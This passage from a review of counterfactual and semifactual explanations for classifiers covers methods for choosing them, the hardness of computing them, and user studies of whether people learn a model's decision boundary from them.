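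Varied factual examples can also expose a flaw in a classifier. For the negative review "the desserts were very bland", one factual example was a sentence that called the sausage very good but that the classifier had also labelled negative. Cai and colleagues checked the training data and found that "sausage" was rare and occurred over four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. A set of near-copies of the dessert sentence would not have revealed this. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which returned such a set, with the original sentence repeated five times. These are selected illustrations, and Cai and colleagues didn't test separately how much the diversity term contributed.

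When several counterfactuals are equally small, we need another way to choose which to include in a set. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, count how many other nearby cases each counterfactual could also explain, and pick the one with the highest count. In one of their examples, two people each differ from the person being explained in two features. The first is also a counterfactual for two other people, at the same distance or less, and the second for only one, so they pick the first. On 12 datasets, this rule left a single best counterfactual in over 80% of cases. It favours counterfactuals that can explain more than one case in a set, but nobody has shown that people learn more from them.

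### Semifactuals that come with a reason

A semifactual shows that a large change would leave the classifier's answer the same, but it does not show why. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. He would still have been approved if he had asked for $65,000, but not $70,000. The paper's method also identifies his credit score as what makes the larger loan possible.

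The method first searches for realistic inputs that differ from the original as much as possible in one feature and as little as possible in the others, but get the same answer from the model. It then moves from the original input to each candidate in small steps and measures how much each feature contributes to the answer at each step. As the loan grows, its contribution to approval falls, while the contribution of the credit score rises even though the score stays at 550. The method picks the candidate for which the changed feature's contribution falls most clearly, and reports the feature whose contribution rises most clearly. Aryal and Keane also looked for this pattern in about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight older methods and found it in 89% of them.

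The pattern depends on features interacting. In the lender's rule, debt contributes the same amount however much income changes, so the method would find no feature whose contribution rises, even though debt affects the decision.

In a user test, 15 people each judged 32 loan decisions and chose the more useful of two semifactuals, one with the added reason and one without. They preferred the version with the reason for 69% of approvals and 80% of refusals. In a second test, another 15 people compared semifactuals that the method rated good with ones it rated bad, all without reasons. They chose those rated good for 69% of approvals and 81% of refusals. These also changed the key feature more, so participants may simply have preferred larger changes. Neither test asked people to predict what the model would do with a new application, so the results don't show whether they learned where the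 boundary is.

If a set already contains counterfactuals, the $65,000 semifactual is useful without the added reason. Together with the refusal at $70,000, it shows that the boundary for someone with Mark's credit score lies between those two amounts.

### Choosing the foil classes

With two classes, as DiCE assumes, there is only one foil. With 200 bird species, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of classes. A viewer who spent ten seconds on one boundary pair for each would need about 55 hours. Limiting each species to three foils would leave at most 600 pairs of classes, or 3% of the total.

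A sensible way to choose them is to look at which classes the model confuses. An accurate model makes too few mistakes for a reliable count, but the class with the second-highest score is available for every input. Suppose that for 50 photographs of crested auklets, the runner-up is the parakeet auklet 28 times, the least auklet 12 times and the rhinoceros auklet 6 times. These three foils then cover 92% of the photographs. (The runner-up isn't always the class with the nearest boundary, because a small change to the image may raise a third class's score faster.)

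By default, the foil (the class to contrast with the prediction) is one that the model confuses with the predicted class. But someone who asks why a bird isn't a cormorant needs the cormorant as the foil, even if the model never confuses the two. A set for training birdwatchers should also include pairs of species that people mix up, since the model may separate them by a feature that people have overlooked.

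### When exact examples are too hard to compute

Finding the examples can also take a lot of computation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in their survey, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, that fast methods exist for finding the closest counterfactual for a linear classifier or a decision tree. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units and NP-hard for ensembles of trees. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, it is NP-complete with yes-or-no features but has a fast solution with continuous features and straight-line distance.

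How hard it is to find a semifactual depends on the definition. Finding the largest change that keeps the answer the same is fast for linear classifiers and NP-complete for ReLU networks. Under another definition, a semifactual is the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take. For ReLU networks, finding that set belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe is harder than NP.

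Settling for a nearly optimal counterfactual doesn't help in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a solution within a factor of

$$2^{p(n)}$$

of the best one, for any polynomial $p$, where $n$ is the size of the model. The proof covers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no features. "Best" here refers to the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which combines the distance from the input with the amount by which the score misses its target.

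These statements are about the hardest possible models. Khouna and colleagues used exact counterfactuals to copy random forests, which shows that some real models are manageable. For continuous features, the question is still largely open. Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to settle for a good enough counterfactual instead of the best one.

Boundary pairs, which are pairs of similar inputs that the classifier labels differently, are a good way to show where the decision boundary lies. They can be found quickly by starting with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The set needs more than one pair to show how the boundary tilts.

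### One set for the model or one for each decision

Examples chosen to explain one decision may be of little help in explaining another person's. A global counterfactual describes a single change that would move every input in a group into the other class. If the change is the same size for every input, it has to be large enough for the one farthest from the boundary. For example, the typical refused applicant, with an income of 25 and a debt of 50, could get the loan by earning 30 more and owing 30 less. The same change would leave an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25 with a debt of −5. Scaling the change for each applicant avoids this problem, since a third of it is enough for the second applicant.

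Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, compared global changes with changes for groups and for single inputs. Their own method sorts inputs into groups while finding a direction for each group, and it penalizes using too many groups. The table gives the number of different directions and the average straight-line distance between inputs and counterfactuals, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The first dataset describes law students, and the second contains artificial points in two interlocking crescents.

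| Type of counterfactual | Law students, linear model | Crescents, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The same change for everyone | 1 direction, 0.58 | 1 direction, 0.66 |
| One direction, adjustable length | 1 direction, 0.18 | 1 direction, 0.45 |
| One direction per group | 20 directions, 0.19 | 17 directions, 0.35 |
| A separate change for each input | 222 directions, 0.21 | 102 directions, 0.20 |

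For the linear model, one direction with an adjustable length works as well as any alternative, because the shortest path to a flat boundary has the same direction everywhere. Separate changes should never be longer than changes along that one direction, so the 0.21 means the search missed the nearest counterfactuals. For the neural network's curved boundary, a single direction more than doubles the distance compared with separate changes, and using 17 directions removes less than half of the difference.

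Many of these counterfactuals also fell where the data are sparse. On the crescents, only 26% of the group counterfactuals were plausible by the study's measure. When Wielopolski and colleagues added a plausibility term, the share rose to 98%, with about 20 directions and nearly the same distance.

A model-wide set of examples gives everyone the same information and only has to be learned once, so it suits an auditor or someone who works with the model every day. An applicant with a single refusal would find examples close to their own case more useful. A compromise is to show a group of several similar cases that the same change would move across the boundary. The next section describes an experiment with such groups.

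A lender could also use both kinds of set. It could publish typical applicants, unusual ones and a few boundary pairs from different parts of the range. It could then give each refused applicant two or three boundary pairs and a semifactual based on their own application.

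## Whether people learn the boundary better from counterfactuals

A person who has seen a few explanations of a lender's classifier might feel that they understand it, might be able to predict its decisions for new applicants, or might be able to name the features it uses. Studies often mix up these outcomes, but a person can achieve one without the others. For example, someone may know that the lender looks at income and debt but not how much income is enough, or may predict most decisions correctly just by assuming that richer people get loans. Counterfactuals have helped people in several experiments, but their advantage over ordinary examples is small or uncertain, and the experiments rarely compare them with typical examples alone.

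### Feeling that one understands

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) measured all three outcomes in the same 45 people, who did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. A computer program advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. It applied thresholds to six factors, such as hours of sleep and planned exercise, and ignored three others, such as mood. Each situation listed three of the nine factors.

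During training, all participants saw 18 situations with the program's advice. One group got no explanation, and another got a rule stating when the advice would have been different. The remaining participants got two past situations that were as similar as possible to the present one, one where the program gave the same advice and one where it gave different advice. In the paper's illustration, the temperature is now 8 degrees, the factual example comes from a day at 7 degrees, and the counterfactual comes from a day at 31. These two examples are too far apart to be a boundary pair, because the threshold could be anywhere between 8 and 31 degrees.

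The participants then predicted the program's advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules picked the right factor much more often than the other two groups. Those who had seen pairs of examples did no better at this than those who had seen no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups predicted the advice, although with about 15 people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate one.

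People who had seen rules also rated their understanding of the program higher than people who had seen no explanation rated theirs. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007) and only a weak correlation with picking the right factor (0.19), which could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, with 45 new participants, the program's advice was right only two thirds of the time. Those who saw either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than those who saw none, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions.

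Typical examples seem to make people feel that they understand a classifier. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network guesses what someone is drawing. When the network failed, some users saw typical drawings of what they had meant to draw, and others saw similar drawings from other classes. Those who saw the typical drawings felt that they understood the network better and thought it more capable. The drawings from other classes did not always improve people's opinion of the network, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limits and surprised people.

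That surprise may be useful to someone who wants to know the boundary. If the network confuses a user's dog with a sheep, the user could learn more from seeing the sheep than from seeing ten typical dogs, even if the network then seems less impressive. The experiment measured users' opinions of the network, so we can't tell which group would have better predicted its next guess.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and on seven qualities, including how understandable and how complete they were. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying. Like the user test of semifactuals with added reasons, these ratings measure which explanations people like. The experiment with insulin doses suggests that we shouldn't infer from them what people have learned.

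### Naming the features a model uses

The strongest evidence against a special role for counterfactuals comes from experiments with two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduced a program that draws them. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. The program can also vary the animal's colour, posture and block shape, as well as the background colour, so researchers can decide which features go with which animal. Because the animals are invented, participants can't rely on what they already know about animals.

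In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to tell the two animals apart. They made the legs ambiguous in some pictures so that the network would also use other features. They then changed one feature at a time and recorded how often the network's classification changed. Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network's classification.

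One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's score into five columns, labeled from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. A second group also saw 50 pictures, but each row showed counterfactual versions of a single animal as its score changed. A third group saw example pictures with highlighted concepts, which are patterns that an algorithm had found inside the network.

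To make the counterfactuals, Sixt and colleagues used a network that can be run backwards. It turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$ and computes a score from that list with a linear classifier, whose weights are $w$. Moving the list in the direction of the weights and turning the result back into a picture gives

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\bigr).$$

$\alpha$ sets the step size. The boundary is flat in the space of these lists, so this step takes the shortest path to the other class in that space, but it may not be the smallest change to the picture.

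Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people, 80 per group. They preregistered the prediction that people would be more accurate with counterfactuals than with the plain display. Average accuracy was 84.5% with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the plain display, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Average accuracy with the concepts was 32.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

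| Feature | Changing it alone changes the network's answer | Correct with the plain display | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs (relevant) | 41.7% of pictures | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour of the animal (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of the blocks (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.5% for turning, 3.6% for bending | 70.4% | 71.0% |

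The averages were similar, but the groups differed on individual features. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but also led more of them to believe that the background mattered. These three differences were significant after a correction for multiple tests, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned the tests in advance. The comparison may also slightly favour counterfactuals, because Sixt and colleagues excluded people who had copied their written answers or badly misunderstood the task. This removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 who saw the plain display.

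The mistake about the background had a clear cause. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. (They weren't entirely wrong. Changing the background alone did change the network's answer for 2.6% of the pictures, so for those pictures it was decisive. Sixt and colleagues counted it as irrelevant because it had no consistent effect in either direction.)

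The counterfactuals also changed the legs, the colour and the shape of the blocks together. Counterfactuals that changed one feature at a time might have worked better.

How much this result counts against counterfactuals depends on what the plain display contained. The display showed both classes and covered the whole range of scores, and one column in five held animals the network was unsure about, so it was not a set of typical examples. The scores also gave people some idea of how close each picture was to the boundary.

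This matters particularly for colour, because a few typical animals of each kind would have given people little reason to suspect that the network used it. In the training pictures, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, but mainly when the leg position was ambiguous. When the legs were clearly placed, each class was red about as often as blue.

The plain display contained this evidence, but many people misread it. An animal with clearly placed legs in the "unsure" column is a sign that something other than the legs matters, yet 14 participants said such pictures were confusing. Others expected a relevant feature to separate the classes perfectly, although earlier examples showed that a feature found in both classes can still affect the answer. One participant dismissed colour because both classes included blue animals, and most people who reasoned this way did not notice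 that the network used colour.

More than one group of participants had difficulty with colour. In Sixt and colleagues' preliminary study, only 49% of participants recognized that colour was relevant. In the earlier study by Schuessler and colleagues, 30 people looked at 150 pictures sorted by score in the same way, and 43% noticed that the network used colour. So around half of the people who see a broad sample of inputs and scores still miss a feature that mostly matters near the boundary.

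These experiments seriously challenge the claim that people need counterfactuals to find out what a classifier uses. A sample of inputs sorted by score is easy to produce and can't introduce misleading changes, and it did about as well as counterfactuals on average. But the experiments aren't evidence that typical examples are enough, because no group saw only the "very certain" columns. Participants also didn't have to say how far the legs must move before the network changes its answer.

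### Predicting the model's answers

A person who knows where the boundary is should be able to predict the model's answers on both sides of it, but many prediction tests are too easy to reveal whether someone knows the boundary. Suppose the model outputs yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$, with $x_2$ spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a viewer believes the threshold is 5. The viewer will correctly predict the model's answers for 90% of random inputs and all typical ones, but will get a third wrong when $x_2$ is between 3 and 6.

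Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, used the harder kind of input. They trained a classifier to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and chose people from the data for whom it gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. The idea for the study came from dairy farmers, who often receive the same illness warning for several similar cows and wanted one explanation for all of them.

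A group counterfactual explains several similar cases with the same target value. Suppose Tom, Mary and Joe work 43, 40 and 22 hours a week, and the classifier predicts that they each earn less than $50,000. Separate counterfactuals might give 50, 62 and 45 hours as the values that would have changed the predictions. A group counterfactual gives 50 hours for all three. This is easier to remember, and people may find the pattern sooner. But like the global changes in the previous section, the common value will usually overshoot the boundary for some members of the group.

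The 207 participants first predicted the classifier's answers for 40 people. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and a counterfactual. They then predicted the answers for 40 new people without help. On these, accuracy was 81.6% for those who had seen separate counterfactuals, 83.9% for those who had seen group counterfactuals, and 83.2% for those who had also learned that the cases belonged to a group.

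The three conditions did not differ significantly overall. Warren and colleagues did find a significant upward trend when they tested for the order they had expected, with separate counterfactuals lowest and group counterfactuals with the hint highest. But group counterfactuals without the hint had the highest average, so the trend only weakly supports their conclusion that group counterfactuals produce modest but definite improvements.

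Participants' accuracy was about 80% during training, perhaps because most people have some idea of who earns more than $50,000. Accuracy rose by about three points between training and test, but everyone had seen counterfactuals and had practised with feedback. No group saw only typical people or no explanations, so we can't attribute the improvement to counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues also used only cases that the classifier got right, so a participant who knew about incomes but nothing about the classifier could do well.

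In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), there was a group without explanations. The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. Some saw no explanation, others saw scores for the importance of each feature, and the rest saw either single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of one value. (The model predicts a price, not a class, so a counterfactual here is a change that would take the price past a chosen threshold.)

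When participants could see the model's estimate, those who also saw intervals came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw single counterfactuals also came closer, but not significantly (p = 0.079). Later, participants saw only the house and had to predict the model's estimate. None of the explanations significantly affected how well they did this.

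Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the other types of explanation, but they found no significant differences between the types. A significant result for one type and a nearly significant one for another isn't good evidence that the first is better. The finding about prediction is more relevant here. People could use the explanations while they had them, but there was no clear sign that they learned about the model from them.

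An interval also doesn't always reveal more of the boundary than a single point. Suppose the lender from earlier sections tells the applicant who earns 40 and owes 25 that any income from 60 to 90, with any debt from 0 to 25, would lead to approval. If the applicant already knows that more income and less debt can only help, they could infer all of this from being told that an income of 60 with a debt of 25 would be approved. Someone who doesn't know that would learn more from the interval.

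Only one of the recent experiments, *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), directly compares real examples with and without counterfactual steps. Its method comes from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the price of a similar one. Suppose the similar house costs $500,000, and the house being valued has 500 square feet more living space but is three miles farther from the centre. The extra space adds $10,000 at $20 per square foot, and the extra distance takes off $15,000 at $5,000 per mile, so the estimate is $495,000.

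Zhang and colleagues replace these fixed rates with the model's estimates. Their method starts from a real example, changes its features in small steps until it matches the house in question, and tracks the model's estimate at each step. People who saw these steps estimated values more accurately than people who saw only the similar houses or people who saw fixed-rate adjustments.

This is good evidence that real examples and counterfactual steps work well together. But the last step has the same features as the house in question, so the explanation nearly states the model's answer. Higher accuracy may show that people could read the explanation, not that they could predict the model without it. Röber and colleagues' results suggest that these two abilities can be quite different. The examples were also similar houses, not typical ones.

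None of these experiments tested the main argument directly. Researchers would have to show one group only typical examples with the model's answers, and show another group the same number of examples, including counterfactuals. They would then ask both groups to predict the model's answers close to its boundary. In the earlier example with four candidate rules, good test inputs would be (5, 5), (2, 6) and (8, 3), because people who had settled on different rules would predict different answers for them.

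### Learning to recognize birds and black holes

Other researchers have used counterfactuals to teach people real categories. These experiments compare counterfactuals with ordinary examples more directly, but they score people's answers against the true category, not the model's prediction. Goyal and colleagues ran one such experiment with the bird photographs from their region-swapping method.

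Each session covered two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo so that the names gave no clues. The participant classified nine photographs with an example of each species in view, then five more from memory. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw only that the answer was wrong. Another group also saw a heatmap of the regions that mattered most for the network's prediction. The counterfactual group saw which regions to swap between the photograph and a photograph of the other species.

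| Feedback after a wrong answer | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 71.1% |
| Heatmap | 74.3% |
| Counterfactual | 78.8% |

The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who did about six sessions each. Goyal and colleagues report that the counterfactual group did better than the group without explanations, but at a confidence level of 87%, below the usual 95%. For the comparison with heatmaps the level was only 51%, so this experiment gives hardly any reason to prefer counterfactuals to heatmaps. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was also higher with counterfactuals (72.4%) than without explanations (61.7%), though such a small group is weak evidence.

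Everyone could see an example of each species during training, so the experiment measured what counterfactuals add to examples. It may have underestimated this, because people saw counterfactuals only after a mistake. Someone who got eight of the nine training photographs right saw only one counterfactual.

*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference with pictures of simulated black holes. The pictures come from two kinds of simulation that differ in how matter flows around the black hole. Ten people studied ordinary pictures of both kinds for three minutes, and ten others studied videos in which a picture of one kind gradually turned into the other. Both groups then classified 50 pictures. Average accuracy was 78% after ordinary pictures and 90% after the videos.

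The videos began with real pictures, so both groups saw real examples. But only one group saw what changes between the two kinds when the rest of the picture stays nearly the same. In one kind, the bright ring is less prominent and the wisps around it are more uniform. Chiquier and colleagues first learned of these differences from the counterfactuals.

Each group had ten people, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, as it was in the four-person pilot with MMD-critic. The counterfactuals also reveal little about any classifier's boundary. Chiquier and colleagues found the direction of change by averaging the numerical descriptions of the pictures in each class and subtracting one average from the other. The result reflects how the classes differ in the data, but a particular classifier might use something else to separate them.

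### What people learn by telling categories apart

Psychologists have studied a related question without any classifier: whether people learn different features when they concentrate on one category than when they concentrate on the difference between two. Goldstone calls a concept isolated if a person's idea of it depends little on other categories, and interrelated if it depends on them heavily. One sign of an isolated concept is that people use features that both categories share. They sometimes classify an item more accurately when it has a feature that is equally common in both, presumably because the feature makes the item look more like a proper member of its category.

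*Evidence for Interrelated and Isolated Concepts from Prototype and Caricature Classifications* (Goldstone, 1993) compares a category's prototype with its caricature, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the category from the other one. If the typical yes input is (5, 8) and the typical no input is (5, 2), a caricature of the yes class might be (5, 9.5), which keeps the shared value of $x_1$ and moves $x_2$ further from the no class. Someone with an isolated concept finds the prototype easier to classify, while someone with an interrelated concept finds the caricature easier.

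Goldstone found that learners formed relatively isolated concepts when they were told to form an image of each category, or when they saw long runs of one category before the other appeared. They formed interrelated concepts when they were told to distinguish the categories, or when the items switched often between them. Carvalho and Goldstone later proposed that order matters because people compare each item with the one before it, and so notice what the two have in common if they belong to the same category and how they differ if they don't.

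This fits the argument about shared features well. Seeing a set of typical examples from one class resembles studying one category many times in a row, and seeing a counterfactual next to the original input resembles switching between categories. People who see only typical albatrosses may think the sea is part of what makes a bird an albatross. But the experiments are less informative about where a class ends. A caricature is farther from the other category than a prototype is, so someone who classifies caricatures well knows which direction separates the categories but may still misplace the boundary between them.

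Research on learning by classifying has produced less consistent results. In classification training, people guess each item's category before seeing the answer, while in observation training they see the item and its label together. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* describes the view that classifying draws attention to the features that distinguish the categories, and lists nine studies in which people learned more from classification than from observation. It also says that classifying is harder, because learners must consider what every category might look like before answering.

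Levering and Kurtz (2015), by contrast, found no advantage for classifying. People who only observed labelled items became more sensitive to how features were distributed within the categories than people who classified them. This may be because someone who only has to tell two categories apart can stop at one reliable difference, while someone who studies the members has more reason to notice what else they share. Knowing what members share is more useful to a viewer who wants to know what a lender's typical customers are like.

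The effect of the task may also help explain why counterfactuals often had only a small advantage in the experiments with explanations. Goyal and colleagues had all participants classify birds during training, and Sixt and colleagues asked everyone to look for features that mattered to the network. People in the comparison groups were therefore already looking for differences between the classes, and had examples of both in front of them. A loan applicant who reads about three typical approved customers has not been asked to look for differences and sees examples of only one class, so a counterfactual could help that applicant more than it helped the participants.
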